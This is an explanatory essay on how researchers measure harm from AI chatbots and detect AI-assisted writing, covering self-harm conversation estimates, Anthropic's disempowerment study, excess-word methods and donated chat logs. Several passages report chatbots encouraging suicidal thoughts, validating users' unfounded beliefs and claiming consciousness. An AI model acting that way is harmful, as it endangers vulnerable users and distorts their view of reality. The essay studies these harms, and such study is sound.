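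Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues used the number of "stars" that programmers had given eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They gradually discounted older stars. Stars probably track interest among programmers, but a criminal can use a project without starring it, and one person can produce thousands of fake videos. The resulting rate, incidents per unit of popularity, is a poor measure of anyone's chance of becoming a victim.

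Hiring shows why counting users is not enough. Nearly all of the largest American companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences, because employers don't have to disclose the number and the software companies don't publish it. Applicants' exposure is ambient, and most of them cannot tell whether AI ranked their CV, so asking them would not help much.

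In medicine, the difficulty is choosing what to divide the number of injured patients by. A hospital could use the number of AI outputs, the number of decisions in which a doctor responded to one, or the number of patient visits in which any AI was running. If ten patients were injured over 100,000 outputs, 2,000 decisions and 500 visits, the rate would be one in 10,000, one in 200 or one in 50. Santoro does not choose between these measures. Counting decisions would capture when AI shapes care, but most electronic health records do not log those decisions. Even a perfect rate would not show whether AI caused the injuries, because that would require a comparison with similar patients treated without AI.

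### Asking a question that data can answer

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to work with incomplete data. They start with a monitoring question in a fixed form: among a given group with a given opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur in a given period? Researchers then estimate the number of harmful events and the exposure separately for two periods.

The researchers prefer a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash reports. Without one, they combine partial sources, and if those are too weak, they ask experts for a plausible range. If the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of a hundred, the method requires the researchers to abstain from giving an estimate. This is sensible because missing data can otherwise be mistaken for an absence of harm.

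When there is enough evidence, the method compares the growth of harm with the growth of exposure and assigns one of four labels:

| Label | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | rising or flat | rising | urgent investigation and possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | rising | falling or flat | continued monitoring |
| Concentrating | falling | rising or flat | protection for those still exposed |
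| Receding | falling or flat | falling | continue the current approach |

The labels describe trends, not the amount of harm. A problem labeled "mitigating" can injure more people every year if use grows faster than the product improves. A falling rate also does not necessarily mean that safeguards are working, although Mengesha and colleagues suggest it does. If a chatbot's first users were unusually troubled and millions of ordinary people joined later, the harm per user would fall even if the chatbot stayed the same.

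If a source always misses nine harms out of ten, its totals will be far too low, but the percentage change between two periods will still be right. This holds only if the share it misses stays constant. News-based counts may not meet that condition, because press interest in chatbots changed a great deal between 2024 and 2025.

The researchers abstain on two of the paper's cases, cyberattacks and deepfake scams, which they label unclassifiable. Attackers do not disclose how often they try, and failed attempts mostly go unreported. The researchers could label voice-cloning fraud only because they measured exposure as the number of people who could be targeted, which they admit is a weak substitute for the number criminals actually approached.

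### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main example is the yearly number of conversations in which someone in the United States seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and an AI system encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

Mengesha and colleagues first used a language model to search the AI Incident Database. For 2024, the model found two matching entries, both individual suicides, with a harm count of two. For 2025, it found 12 entries, with a harm count of between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 12 described individual cases and three described safety tests. The other three were composite stories about a wider problem, and two of them accounted for almost all of the increase. Those two were an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms, and OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

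The paper treats database counts as a minimum for the true number of harms, but this range does not work as one. OpenAI's statement was about what users wrote, so it could not show how many of them received a harmful reply. Counting such statements can also make a company's product look more dangerous the more the company discloses. As of May 2026, Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot, so databases had no such statement from Google to count.

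The OECD monitor produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent rise of almost tenfold. After removing duplicates and composite stories, the researchers had one case for 2024, with a total harm count of one, and three for 2025, with a total harm count of four. These are too few cases to show a trend. The researchers also compared the language model's judgements with those of human readers, but on only two questions, and they describe this as a basic check.

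Mengesha and colleagues could not answer the question from the databases, so they used published figures for ChatGPT's users and web traffic to estimate how many people in the United States used conversational AI systems each week. They estimated about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. The later figure is about 70% of the country's population, and it probably counts people more than once if they use several chatbots.

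They then applied two figures from OpenAI. About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had also tested its models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and from its results the researchers estimated the share of undesirable replies at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The yearly totals were:

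| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Those with an undesirable reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with an undesirable reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, so the label is "mitigating". To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. In a simulation, the probability was 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". The error factors were rough guesses, so these probabilities are less precise than the decimal places suggest.

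The yearly totals also leave out what happened during 2025. In January 2024, 34 million weekly users would have had about 224,000 relevant conversations, of which 60%, or roughly 135,000, went badly. In December 2025 there were about 1.6 million, but the rate was 8%, so around 128,000 went badly. If the number of users grew steadily in 2025, more than 600,000 conversations went badly in July. On the paper's own assumptions, monthly harm rose steeply and then fell back to about where it had started, while the annual comparison shows a rise of two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a reversal within a period.

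It is also doubtful that millions of conversations went badly. The 60% came from tests on conversations chosen because they were challenging, and most real ones are presumably easier to handle. The trend is less sensitive to that choice, but it depends just as much on OpenAI's figures. Because the researchers used 0.15% for every month of both years, exposure grew at the same rate as the number of users. The fall in harm per exposure reflects only OpenAI's finding that its newer models did better on its own tests.

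Applying that finding to every chatbot is risky, though the finding itself may well be true. The risk is greatest for teenagers, who feature in most of the best-known suicide cases. Many of them use character platforms, which tend to agree with users and validate what they say. The largest, Character.AI, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. The estimate assumes its replies improved as much as ChatGPT's.

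The example is still useful because it separates growth in use from changes in safety and shows which assumption matters most. Having outsiders test several chatbots' replies to the same conversations every few months would improve the answer more than a thousand extra news reports would.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in an October 2025 announcement about how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It also reported that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

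These numbers include people who would have been suicidal or psychotic without ChatGPT, and some who may have found help through it, so they do not show how many people it has harmed. For the monitoring question, the 0.15% belongs in the denominator because it describes occasions when a bad reply could do damage. If the share were higher among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, after adjusting for their earlier health, it would be closer to a marker of effect, but the headline figures do not include that comparison.

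OpenAI warned that such rare events are hard to measure and that small changes in method can alter the result considerably. Suppose the true share of users with suicidal plans were 0.05%, and the detection software found all of them but also wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users. The software would be 99.9% accurate but would report 0.15%, three times the true figure. It could also undercount, because people in crisis often hint at their plans instead of stating them.

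In January 2026, Anthropic published a study of "disempowerment", which is closer to a slow harm. The company analysed 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for signs that the exchange could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's own values or lead the user to act against them. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's unfounded belief that others are persecuting them, or write a message to a partner that the user sends word for word.

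Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations and were more common in those about relationships and other personal matters. The potential for disempowerment rose over time. Users tended to rate these conversations higher than others, so a company that relied on complaints or satisfaction scores could miss the problem.

The study measured the potential for disempowerment in transcripts, not actual changes in people's lives. A person who asks a chatbot to write a difficult message may be giving up a decision or just saving time, and the transcript often doesn't show which. The rise over time might come from changes in the model, in the users or in what they are willing to discuss. But the study could find patterns that would never reach an incident database, and only Anthropic had the conversations needed to find them.

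### What outsiders cannot check

The companies have a strong reason not to release conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and removing names does not always hide who they are. Anthropic used software to classify and summarise the conversations so its researchers did not have to read each one. OpenAI cited its users' privacy in 2025 when it resisted *The New York Times*'s demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations in a copyright lawsuit against the company. Companies also have self-interested reasons for caution, since a published figure can be used in a lawsuit or, as OpenAI's did, end up in an incident database.

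As a result, outsiders cannot repeat the measurements. They cannot draw a new sample, check how often the software mislabelled a conversation, or find out what happened to the people involved. Outsiders could compare the St. Louis teeth with government milk figures and Finnish teeth, but they have no second source for the share of ChatGPT users who talk about suicide.

The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, believes AI companies almost certainly track harm to users internally but do not publish their data or detailed methods. This criticism is a little unfair to Anthropic, which described its method in a research paper, though the conversations remain private. The group is right that companies cannot be compared when their methods are incompatible. OpenAI reports percentages of weekly users, while Anthropic reports percentages of conversations, and a heavy user may have hundreds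 of conversations.

Outsiders can send test messages to many models and score the replies without private data. But most do so through an interface for programmers, which lacks the extra instructions and design features of the consumer app. Character.AI offers researchers no such interface. Testers also usually simulate the user, while some of the worst cases developed over thousands of messages with a real person.

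Privacy does not rule out independent checks. A company could let an outside laboratory run its own software on a random sample of conversations inside the company's systems and publish only the totals. The company could also publish the error rates of its detection software without revealing any conversations. Both options would require the company's cooperation. Researchers can work without it by asking users for copies of their own chats.

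## Traces of AI in published text

AI companies keep their users' conversations private, but much of what people write with chatbots ends up in public. Scientific papers, press releases and job advertisements are dated, and archives hold millions from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "crucial". Without data from any company, researchers can use the rise in these words after 2022 to estimate how much of the text AI helped to write.

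Traces of AI in published text are the closest existing counterpart to strontium-90 in baby teeth. They indicate exposure, have a baseline from before it began, and, like the St. Louis results, mostly describe groups. But the vocabulary of writers and models changes from year to year, whereas strontium-90 in a finished tooth crown only decays, at a known rate.

### Counting excess words

During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists compared the number of deaths with the number they expected from earlier years, so they could count undiagnosed victims. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the same idea to the words in 15.1 million English abstracts published between 2010 and 2024 and listed in the biomedical index PubMed.

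For each word, they calculated p, the share of 2024 abstracts that contained it. They then estimated q, the share expected without AI, by extending the word's growth between 2021 and 2022 for two more years. They skipped 2023 because ChatGPT might already have affected it. If a word had been declining, they assumed it would stay at its 2022 level, which kept the estimated excess small.

The gap, p − q, was 5.2 percentage points for "potential". A rare word can have a tiny gap and still stand out, so the paper also reports the ratio p/q. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected.

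Words also become popular for reasons unrelated to AI. Kobak and colleagues therefore sorted the excess words into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate", without looking at the year each had risen. For 2021 they found 190 excess words, nearly all of them content words, mostly about COVID. For 2024 they found 454, nearly all of them style words. A new disease could explain a sudden rise in "coronavirus" but not in "underscores".

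An example with invented numbers shows how the gap leads to an estimate. Suppose a database adds 10,000 abstracts a year, and the marker words are "delve", "crucial" and "intricate". At least one of them appears in 900 abstracts in 2021 and 1,000 in 2022, so the expected number for 2024 is 1,200. The actual number is 2,000, which is 800 more than expected, so AI helped with at least 8% of that year's abstracts. The example counts abstracts instead of words because an abstract that contains all three words would otherwise count three times.

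The true share could be much higher. Suppose AI assisted 2,000 of the abstracts and 52% of those contained a marker word, while 12% of the other 8,000 did. That gives 1,040 plus 960, the same total of 2,000 abstracts with a marker word, but the true share is 20%. The gap leaves out AI-assisted abstracts that contain no marker word and those that would have contained one anyway.

Kobak and colleagues calculated the gap using two lists with no words in common. The 291 rare words on one list gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points, and the ten common words on the other gave 13.4. They concluded that AI had helped with at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. For comparison, four COVID-related words produced a gap of 6.9 points at their peak in 2021.

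### From 13.5% to 89%

Two of the same researchers, with a new co-author, have since published much higher figures. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) studied the full text of about 1.2 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive. They estimate that 77% of the papers published in 2025, and 89% of those from December, show signs of AI assistance. 王 (2026) reports in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* that Kobak at first thought the team had made a mistake.

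Part of the increase comes from a better formula:

AI-assisted share ≥ (p − q) / (1 − q)

In the invented example, 1,200 abstracts would have contained a marker word anyway, so an excess could appear only among the other 8,800. Dividing 800 by 8,800 raises the minimum from 8% to 9.1%. If the list of marker words is long enough that almost every AI-assisted paper contains at least one, the minimum comes close to the true share, and Holzwarth and colleagues treat it as an estimate of that share.

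They also looked at whole papers, which give an author many more places to use AI than an abstract does. For 2024, the estimated share that used AI is 31% for abstracts and 52% for full papers under the new method. A paper counts even if AI polished only one paragraph, so the 89% does not mean that AI wrote nine-tenths of biomedical research. In passages of equal length from December 2025, they found signs of AI in 68% of discussion passages and 32% of methods passages.

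The weak point is the expected share, q, because nobody can observe how people would have written in 2025 without AI, however many papers are collected. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated it by extending trends from 2018 to 2022 as far as the end of 2025. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026) quotes an astronomy study that makes the same point about the whole field: the necessary frequency "stopped being observable in November 2022".

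A small error in q, the share of papers that would contain at least one listed word without AI, can change the estimate a lot. With one fixed list, the share of papers containing at least one of the words rose from 83% in 2022 to 95% in 2025, and the estimated share with AI assistance was 68%. That implies a q of about 84%. If q were 90%, the same calculation would give 50%. The team tested its method on simulated papers and came within two percentage points of the right answer each time, but the simulation supplied the human word frequencies, so it did not test the assumed value of q.

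Other evidence suggests the high figures are plausible. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents said they used AI to help with writing. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applied the original, more cautious method to engineering abstracts and found that the minimum share with AI-assisted writing rose from 15.3% in 2024 to 26.9% in 2025. It is safe to conclude that AI-assisted writing has become common in science and was still spreading in 2025. It is much less certain whether the share of biomedical papers written with AI assistance is nearer 60% or 90%.

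### Treating text as a mixture

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, studied text outside science with a different method. They treat a collection of documents as a mixture:

observed text = (1 − a) × human text + a × AI text

Here *a* is the AI-assisted share. The researchers measure word frequencies for human text in documents written before ChatGPT, and for AI text in documents they generated with a model. They find the value of *a* that best fits all the observed word frequencies together. If a word made up 2 in every 1,000 words of human text, 10 in every 1,000 of AI text and 3.6 in every 1,000 of the observed text (again, invented numbers), *a* would be 20%.

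| Text | Documents | AI-assisted share in 2023 | AI-assisted share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to a US consumer finance agency | 687,241 | 15.3% (August) | 17.7% (August) |
| Company press releases, Newswire | part of 537,413 | 24.3% (December) | 23.8% (September) |
| Company press releases, PRNewswire | part of 537,413 | 16.4% (December) | 16.5% (September) |
| United Nations press releases | 15,919 | 10.1% (third quarter) | 13.7% (third quarter) |
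| LinkedIn job advertisements, all firms | 304 million | 3–4% (October) | no data |
| LinkedIn job advertisements, small firms | 1.4 million | 5–10% (October) | no data |

Among small firms founded after 2015, the share in job advertisements reached about 14%. The paper's abstract gives its figure for job advertisements as of late 2024, although those data end in October 2023. Its figure of 24% for press releases comes from Newswire alone.

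These percentages are shares of sentences, while those of Kobak and colleagues are shares of abstracts. The 17.7% for complaints could mean that about one person in six had a chatbot write the whole complaint, or that about one in three had it write half.

These results cover both personal and ambient exposure. Someone who has a chatbot write a complaint to a bank is using AI personally. A job seeker who reads an AI-written job advertisement is exposed through the employer, probably without knowing it, and a company's records of chatbot use would not identify that reader.

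To check the method, Liang and colleagues mixed AI text into human-written documents from 2022, before ChatGPT came out, in proportions from 0% to 25%. The estimates were always within 3.3 percentage points of the true share. In the detailed results for complaints and press releases, every estimate was too high. Even with no AI text, the method found 1.8% in complaints and 2.9% in PRNewswire releases, so the published figures are probably two or three points too high.

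The check is less informative about how people use chatbots, because the researchers produced the AI text themselves. A user's request to "make this angrier" may produce different words than a researcher's request to expand an outline. Holzwarth and colleagues mention two earlier studies that applied the mixture method to the same computer science abstracts from early 2024. One estimated 35% and the other 18%, because they had used different prompts and models. However, Liang and colleagues found similar trends when they repeated their analysis of press releases with two newer models.

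The excess-word method avoids this problem because it does not need samples of AI text, but it cannot distinguish AI assistance from other causes of a sudden change in style. Both methods depend on a baseline of human writing that gets older every year.

### When the words change

"Delve" became notorious as a sign of ChatGPT in early 2024. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that its frequency in scientific abstracts dropped soon afterwards, while that of "significant", a more ordinary word that ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. Geng and Trotta suggest that researchers had started to select or edit what chatbots gave them.

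The models may also have changed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers. Of 17 words known as signs of AI, 11 were more than twice as common in 2024 as in 2021 and 2022, but seven of those had fallen below their earlier level by 2026. The study attributes the decline mainly to newer models, because only some of the words fell. This argument is not conclusive, since authors would also remove only the words they had heard were signs of AI. But GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, has a much weaker preference for "delve" than earlier models. Authors probably account for much of the early decline, and models for more of the later decline.

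Thelwall (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, found the same mixed pattern in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. Some marker words became less common between 2024 and 2025, while others kept rising. Models also seem to avoid "thus" and "moreover", so a drop in those words could be a sign of AI use.

Tracking a long list of words, or combinations of words, is safer than tracking a single word. A researcher who followed only "delve" would conclude that AI writing peaked in 2024. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, found that 1.3% of papers containing "delve" also contained "underscore" in 2022, rising to 59.3% in 2024. An author may like either word, but such a large increase in their use together is hard to explain without AI.

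This drift makes a plateau hard to interpret. Liang and colleagues' estimate of the AI-assisted share of press releases hardly changed during 2024, and they mention two possible reasons. The companies willing to use AI may all have started by then, or AI writing may have kept spreading in a style the method recognised less well, since its reference text came from GPT-3.5, an early model. In biomedical abstracts, Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate rose from 31% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, so growth had not stopped everywhere.

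Editing can also hide AI use. An author who rewrites a chatbot's draft may remove all the marker words, and one who uses a chatbot only to correct grammar may never introduce any. The estimated share for 2025 was 37% in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere. Researchers who write in a second language have more reason to use AI, but Kobak and colleagues note that native speakers may be better at noticing and deleting unnatural words.

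Marker words that remain do not show what the AI did. Andrew Gray of University College London, whom 王 quotes, objects that these methods cannot distinguish a paper that a chatbot generated from one whose grammar it corrected. A careful Korean biologist who used a chatbot to correct grammar could leave the same trace as a fraudster selling fake papers.

### From writing to speech

AI-assisted text is more like the milk in the fallout studies than the teeth, because it shows what is in circulation but not what people have absorbed. Unscripted speech may be closer to the teeth, since speakers have to choose the words themselves.

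Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes, using software to exclude those that sounded scripted. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than expected 13 to 18 months after the release, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall.

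Of the 36 words that ChatGPT preferred most strongly, 28 became more common in the science and technology podcasts, though the increase was statistically clear for only 13. The software that identified unscripted speech was about 90% accurate, so some hosts may have been reading from AI-written notes. Speakers may also have picked up the words through ambient exposure, from AI-written articles or from one another.

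In an experiment with 496 people, the researchers tested whether a chatbot directly influences people's choice of words. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for each object, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Because the researchers assigned the words at random, this is good evidence that chatbots can influence how people speak. But people also copy words from human partners, and the experiment could not show whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

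If people start to write like chatbots, some of the excess words in papers will come from authors who did not use AI. The podcast figures suggest that this was a minor problem in 2024 and that most of the excess came directly from AI. Speakers used "delve" at most about one and a half times as often as expected, while "delves" was 28 times as common as expected in biomedical abstracts.

Later, the use of "delve" in podcasts fell below the level expected without ChatGPT, by 15% in science and technology and 35% in the general sample, possibly because people had begun to avoid a word that made them sound like a chatbot. That would also be an effect of AI, but a survey that measured only excess use of "delve" would record no exposure.

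### Linking the trace to outcomes

A rise in marker words shows that AI-assisted writing has spread, but not that anyone is worse off. To link AI text to an outcome, researchers have to determine which documents contain it, just as a study of illness needed teeth that could be matched to named children. This is harder than estimating how common AI text is across a collection, because a single abstract has only a few hundred words.

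In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues looked for signs of AI use in about 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They classed an author as an AI user from the first abstract that looked AI-assisted. Depending on the archive, these authors then posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar authors who showed no sign of AI use.

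Kusumegi and colleagues also found that, among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a journal or conference by June 2024, while among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that polished AI language often hides weak research.

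The evidence also has other explanations. Authors who edit AI text carefully are likely to escape detection, as the researchers acknowledge. The flagged papers may come disproportionately from careless authors, whose research might have been weak even without AI. Reviewers may also mark down a paper because it sounds like a chatbot. As for productivity, someone about to post many papers has more chances to be flagged, so the apparent start of AI use may coincide with a busy period that AI did not cause. Kusumegi and colleagues warn against treating their estimates as causal without strong assumptions.

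A study of doctoral students bears more directly on whether AI weakens skills. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, examined nearly all American dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics since 2019. They used Pangram, a commercial detector whose maker gave them free credits and a discount. Pangram detected AI writing in 29% of the dissertations from 2026 and in none from before 2023, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human writing for AI. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI.

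The researchers then looked up the graduates' jobs on LinkedIn. *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (李, 2026) reports that among graduates with a first degree from the United States, AI users were 17% less likely to work in universities and 16% more likely to work in industry. The link was weaker among those whose first degree was from elsewhere.

Gross worries that students who hand over their writing may not learn to develop and test an argument. But a job in industry is not a harm, and it often pays better. Gross also told reporters that students who already planned to leave academia may be more willing to use AI because they do not expect anyone to judge them by their dissertation. In that case the career plan would explain the AI use, not the reverse. Comparing students who started with the same plans would help separate the two explanations, and testing how well students write and reason without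 AI would measure the skills Gross is worried about.

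## Chat histories donated by users

Published text seldom shows what a chatbot said to a particular person, but users have copies of their conversations and can give them to researchers without involving the company in the study. Donating a chat history is the closest equivalent to mailing in a baby tooth, because both are records that formed before any researcher asked for them.

### What an export contains

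ChatGPT users can request their data through the app's settings. OpenAI may take up to seven days to prepare the download, and the link expires after 24 hours. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), the download includes the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies, with the date of each message and the model that wrote each reply. Other files in the download contain the user's profile, ratings of replies, and uploaded documents and images.

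In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) secures this access. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Article 20 entitles them to receive the data they provided, in a machine-readable format, and pass it on to someone else. Article 15 is probably more useful to researchers studying harm, because they need the chatbot's replies, which may not count as data the user provided.

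Half of the 300 donors in Karnam and colleagues' study lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally does not apply. Some American states have similar laws, but many of these donors could probably take part only because OpenAI offers everyone the same export.

In late 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the right of access, in a separate package from the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mondaq, a legal news site, quotes wording that would let companies charge for or reject requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company might argue that donating chats to science is such a purpose. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the change would weaken a central tool for uncovering discrimination and unlawful use of data. Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, noted that journalists, trade unionists and researchers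 use this right.

Even if users have a secure right to their data, the company decides what the file looks like. OpenAI has already replaced the web page that displayed the chats in earlier exports. It also lets administrators of university accounts decide whether members can export anything. Chats that the user deleted are normally missing from the file, and they may be the ones that embarrassed or frightened the user most.

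### Knowing that someone will read it

Researchers can also study chats without asking users to export them. WildChat contains 4.7 million conversations from a website where people used OpenAI's models after agreeing to share what they wrote. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had made public through shared links.

Both collections are large, but WildChat users knew that others would read their conversations, and ShareChat users picked theirs for an audience. Someone in the middle of a breakdown is unlikely to talk to a chatbot knowing that others will read the conversation, or to pick one to share. The two collections are also hard to compare. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that a difference between them could come from how each was put together, the users' countries or the model versions.

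Karnam and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for existing chats, which the donors had not written with researchers in mind. They recruited donors through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and offered each person $5 for their conversations. They collected the files between July 2025 and January 2026, but the oldest chats dated from December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release.

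For comparison, the team drew 300 of WildChat's most active users, who had met the same minimum of 100 conversations and 90 days of activity:

| | WildChat's active users | Donated histories |
|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | 300 |
| Conversations | 125,495 | 138,231 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Average period of activity | 333 days | 714 days |

The donated conversations were more than twice as long, so they are better for studying problems that develop slowly.

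The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the conversations. Its labels matched those of human readers 70% to 83% of the time, depending on the question. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1% of conversations, and mental health accounted for 5.7%.

The share of donors who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. This measure can rise just because people chat more. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly gave the companion label to 1% of exchanges. A donor who never treated ChatGPT as a companion would have about a 40% chance of being counted in a month with 50 exchanges, and about a 70% chance in a month with 120. The average share of each donor's exchanges with this label is a better measure, and it rose from 5.7% to 9.1% over the same period.

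The minimum of 100 conversations also excluded people who had tried ChatGPT and lost interest, so the sample was more likely to show growing reliance.

The donated chats give more reliable evidence of a change in ChatGPT itself. The share of its messages with human-like language, such as "I am glad", rose from about 30% in mid-2024 to about 60% at the end of the study. Donors' tendency to address it like a person stayed between 20% and 30%. The definition of human-like language was so broad that even the word "I" could count, but the change seems to have come from the product rather than its users. Outsiders could not have learned this from OpenAI's published percentages.

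*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reused the same donations to study what ChatGPT stores in its memory about each user.

### Adding a health questionnaire

Chat histories show exposure in great detail, but a study of harm also needs a marker of effect. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected both in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*. In spring 2026 they recruited 766 ChatGPT users from the United States, Britain and Canada through Prolific. The participants donated 187,093 conversations and completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression in the previous two weeks. Of these participants, 195 scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate symptoms.

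A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, labelled the conversations. To stop heavy users from dominating the results, the researchers calculated a figure for each participant and then averaged these within each group:

| | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations about loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |
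| Conversations seeking emotional support* | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Replies recommending a professional** | 16.0% | 16.9% |

\* In a subset made up of all health conversations and an equal number of others.
\** In health and mental health conversations only.

People with more symptoms asked for support about twice as often, but ChatGPT was hardly more likely to suggest that they see a professional. This isn't necessarily a failure, since many health questions don't call for a doctor and ChatGPT did not have anyone's symptom score. The researchers also describe their labels as exploratory and unvalidated.

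Sehgal and colleagues then tested whether software could identify the people with depression symptoms from their language alone. The best version found roughly 95 of the 195 but also flagged about 184 people who scored below 10. They concluded that it was too weak for screening. The result is a reason to doubt that illness can be measured directly from chats, as a laboratory measures strontium in a tooth.

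The results fit at least three explanations. Depressed people may turn to ChatGPT for support, ChatGPT may make some people more depressed, or something else, such as insomnia, may cause both low mood and late-night chatting. The exports covered a median of 13 active months, but the questionnaire covered only two weeks. When the researchers used only chats from the 90 days before the survey, the gap in mental health conversations was slightly wider, at 6.5% against 3.2%. This suggests that old chats were not responsible for the difference, but it does not show whether the low mood or the chatting came first. The donors could supply their old conversations but no matching record of their moods, so asking them about their symptoms every few months would help.

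An earlier study, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), shows the effect of letting users choose whether to donate. It surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a companion service. Only 237 of them donated chats, although the researchers paid $20 for the chats and $4 for the survey. Donors had to install a browser extension and download files, which probably put off people who were less comfortable with computers.

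The chats revealed companionship use that the survey missed. Only 11.8% of all participants named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 92.9% of donors had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. The exact figure is doubtful, because the paper also reports that 47.8% of donors who had not named companionship as their main reason had such a conversation. Too few people had named it for both percentages to be right. Still, many people evidently used the chatbots for company without regarding that as their main purpose.

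Companionship use was associated with lower well-being whether the researchers identified that use by the main reason people gave for using a chatbot, by how they described it, or by their chats. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unhappy people may be more likely to seek a chatbot's company. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) took the next step by measuring Character.AI users' well-being twice.

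Zhang and colleagues adjusted their results for differences between donors and non-donors, but they could not adjust for the conversations that donors held back. Parents in St. Louis could not tell how much strontium-90 was in a tooth, so they could not keep the worst ones at home. Someone donating chats can read them first. Donors can also edit their chats, since an export is mostly ordinary text. Editing is unlikely to matter much when people donate for a few dollars, but it could matter in a lawsuit.

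### Nineteen people with delusions

Studies of ordinary users contain few severe cases, so Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, looked for people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They advertised a survey between September 2025 and January 2026 and got more logs through journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group. They collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people, an average of more than 20,000 messages per person. One of the 19 had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

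The researchers read samples of the logs and defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked every message against these definitions. Its decisions matched the researchers' own on 77.9% of 560 examples. It did worse at identifying violent thoughts. Two researchers read 133 messages that it had classed as expressing them and found that only 82 did. It was right about 69 of 81 messages on suicide or self-harm. Nobody checked all the other messages for cases it had missed.

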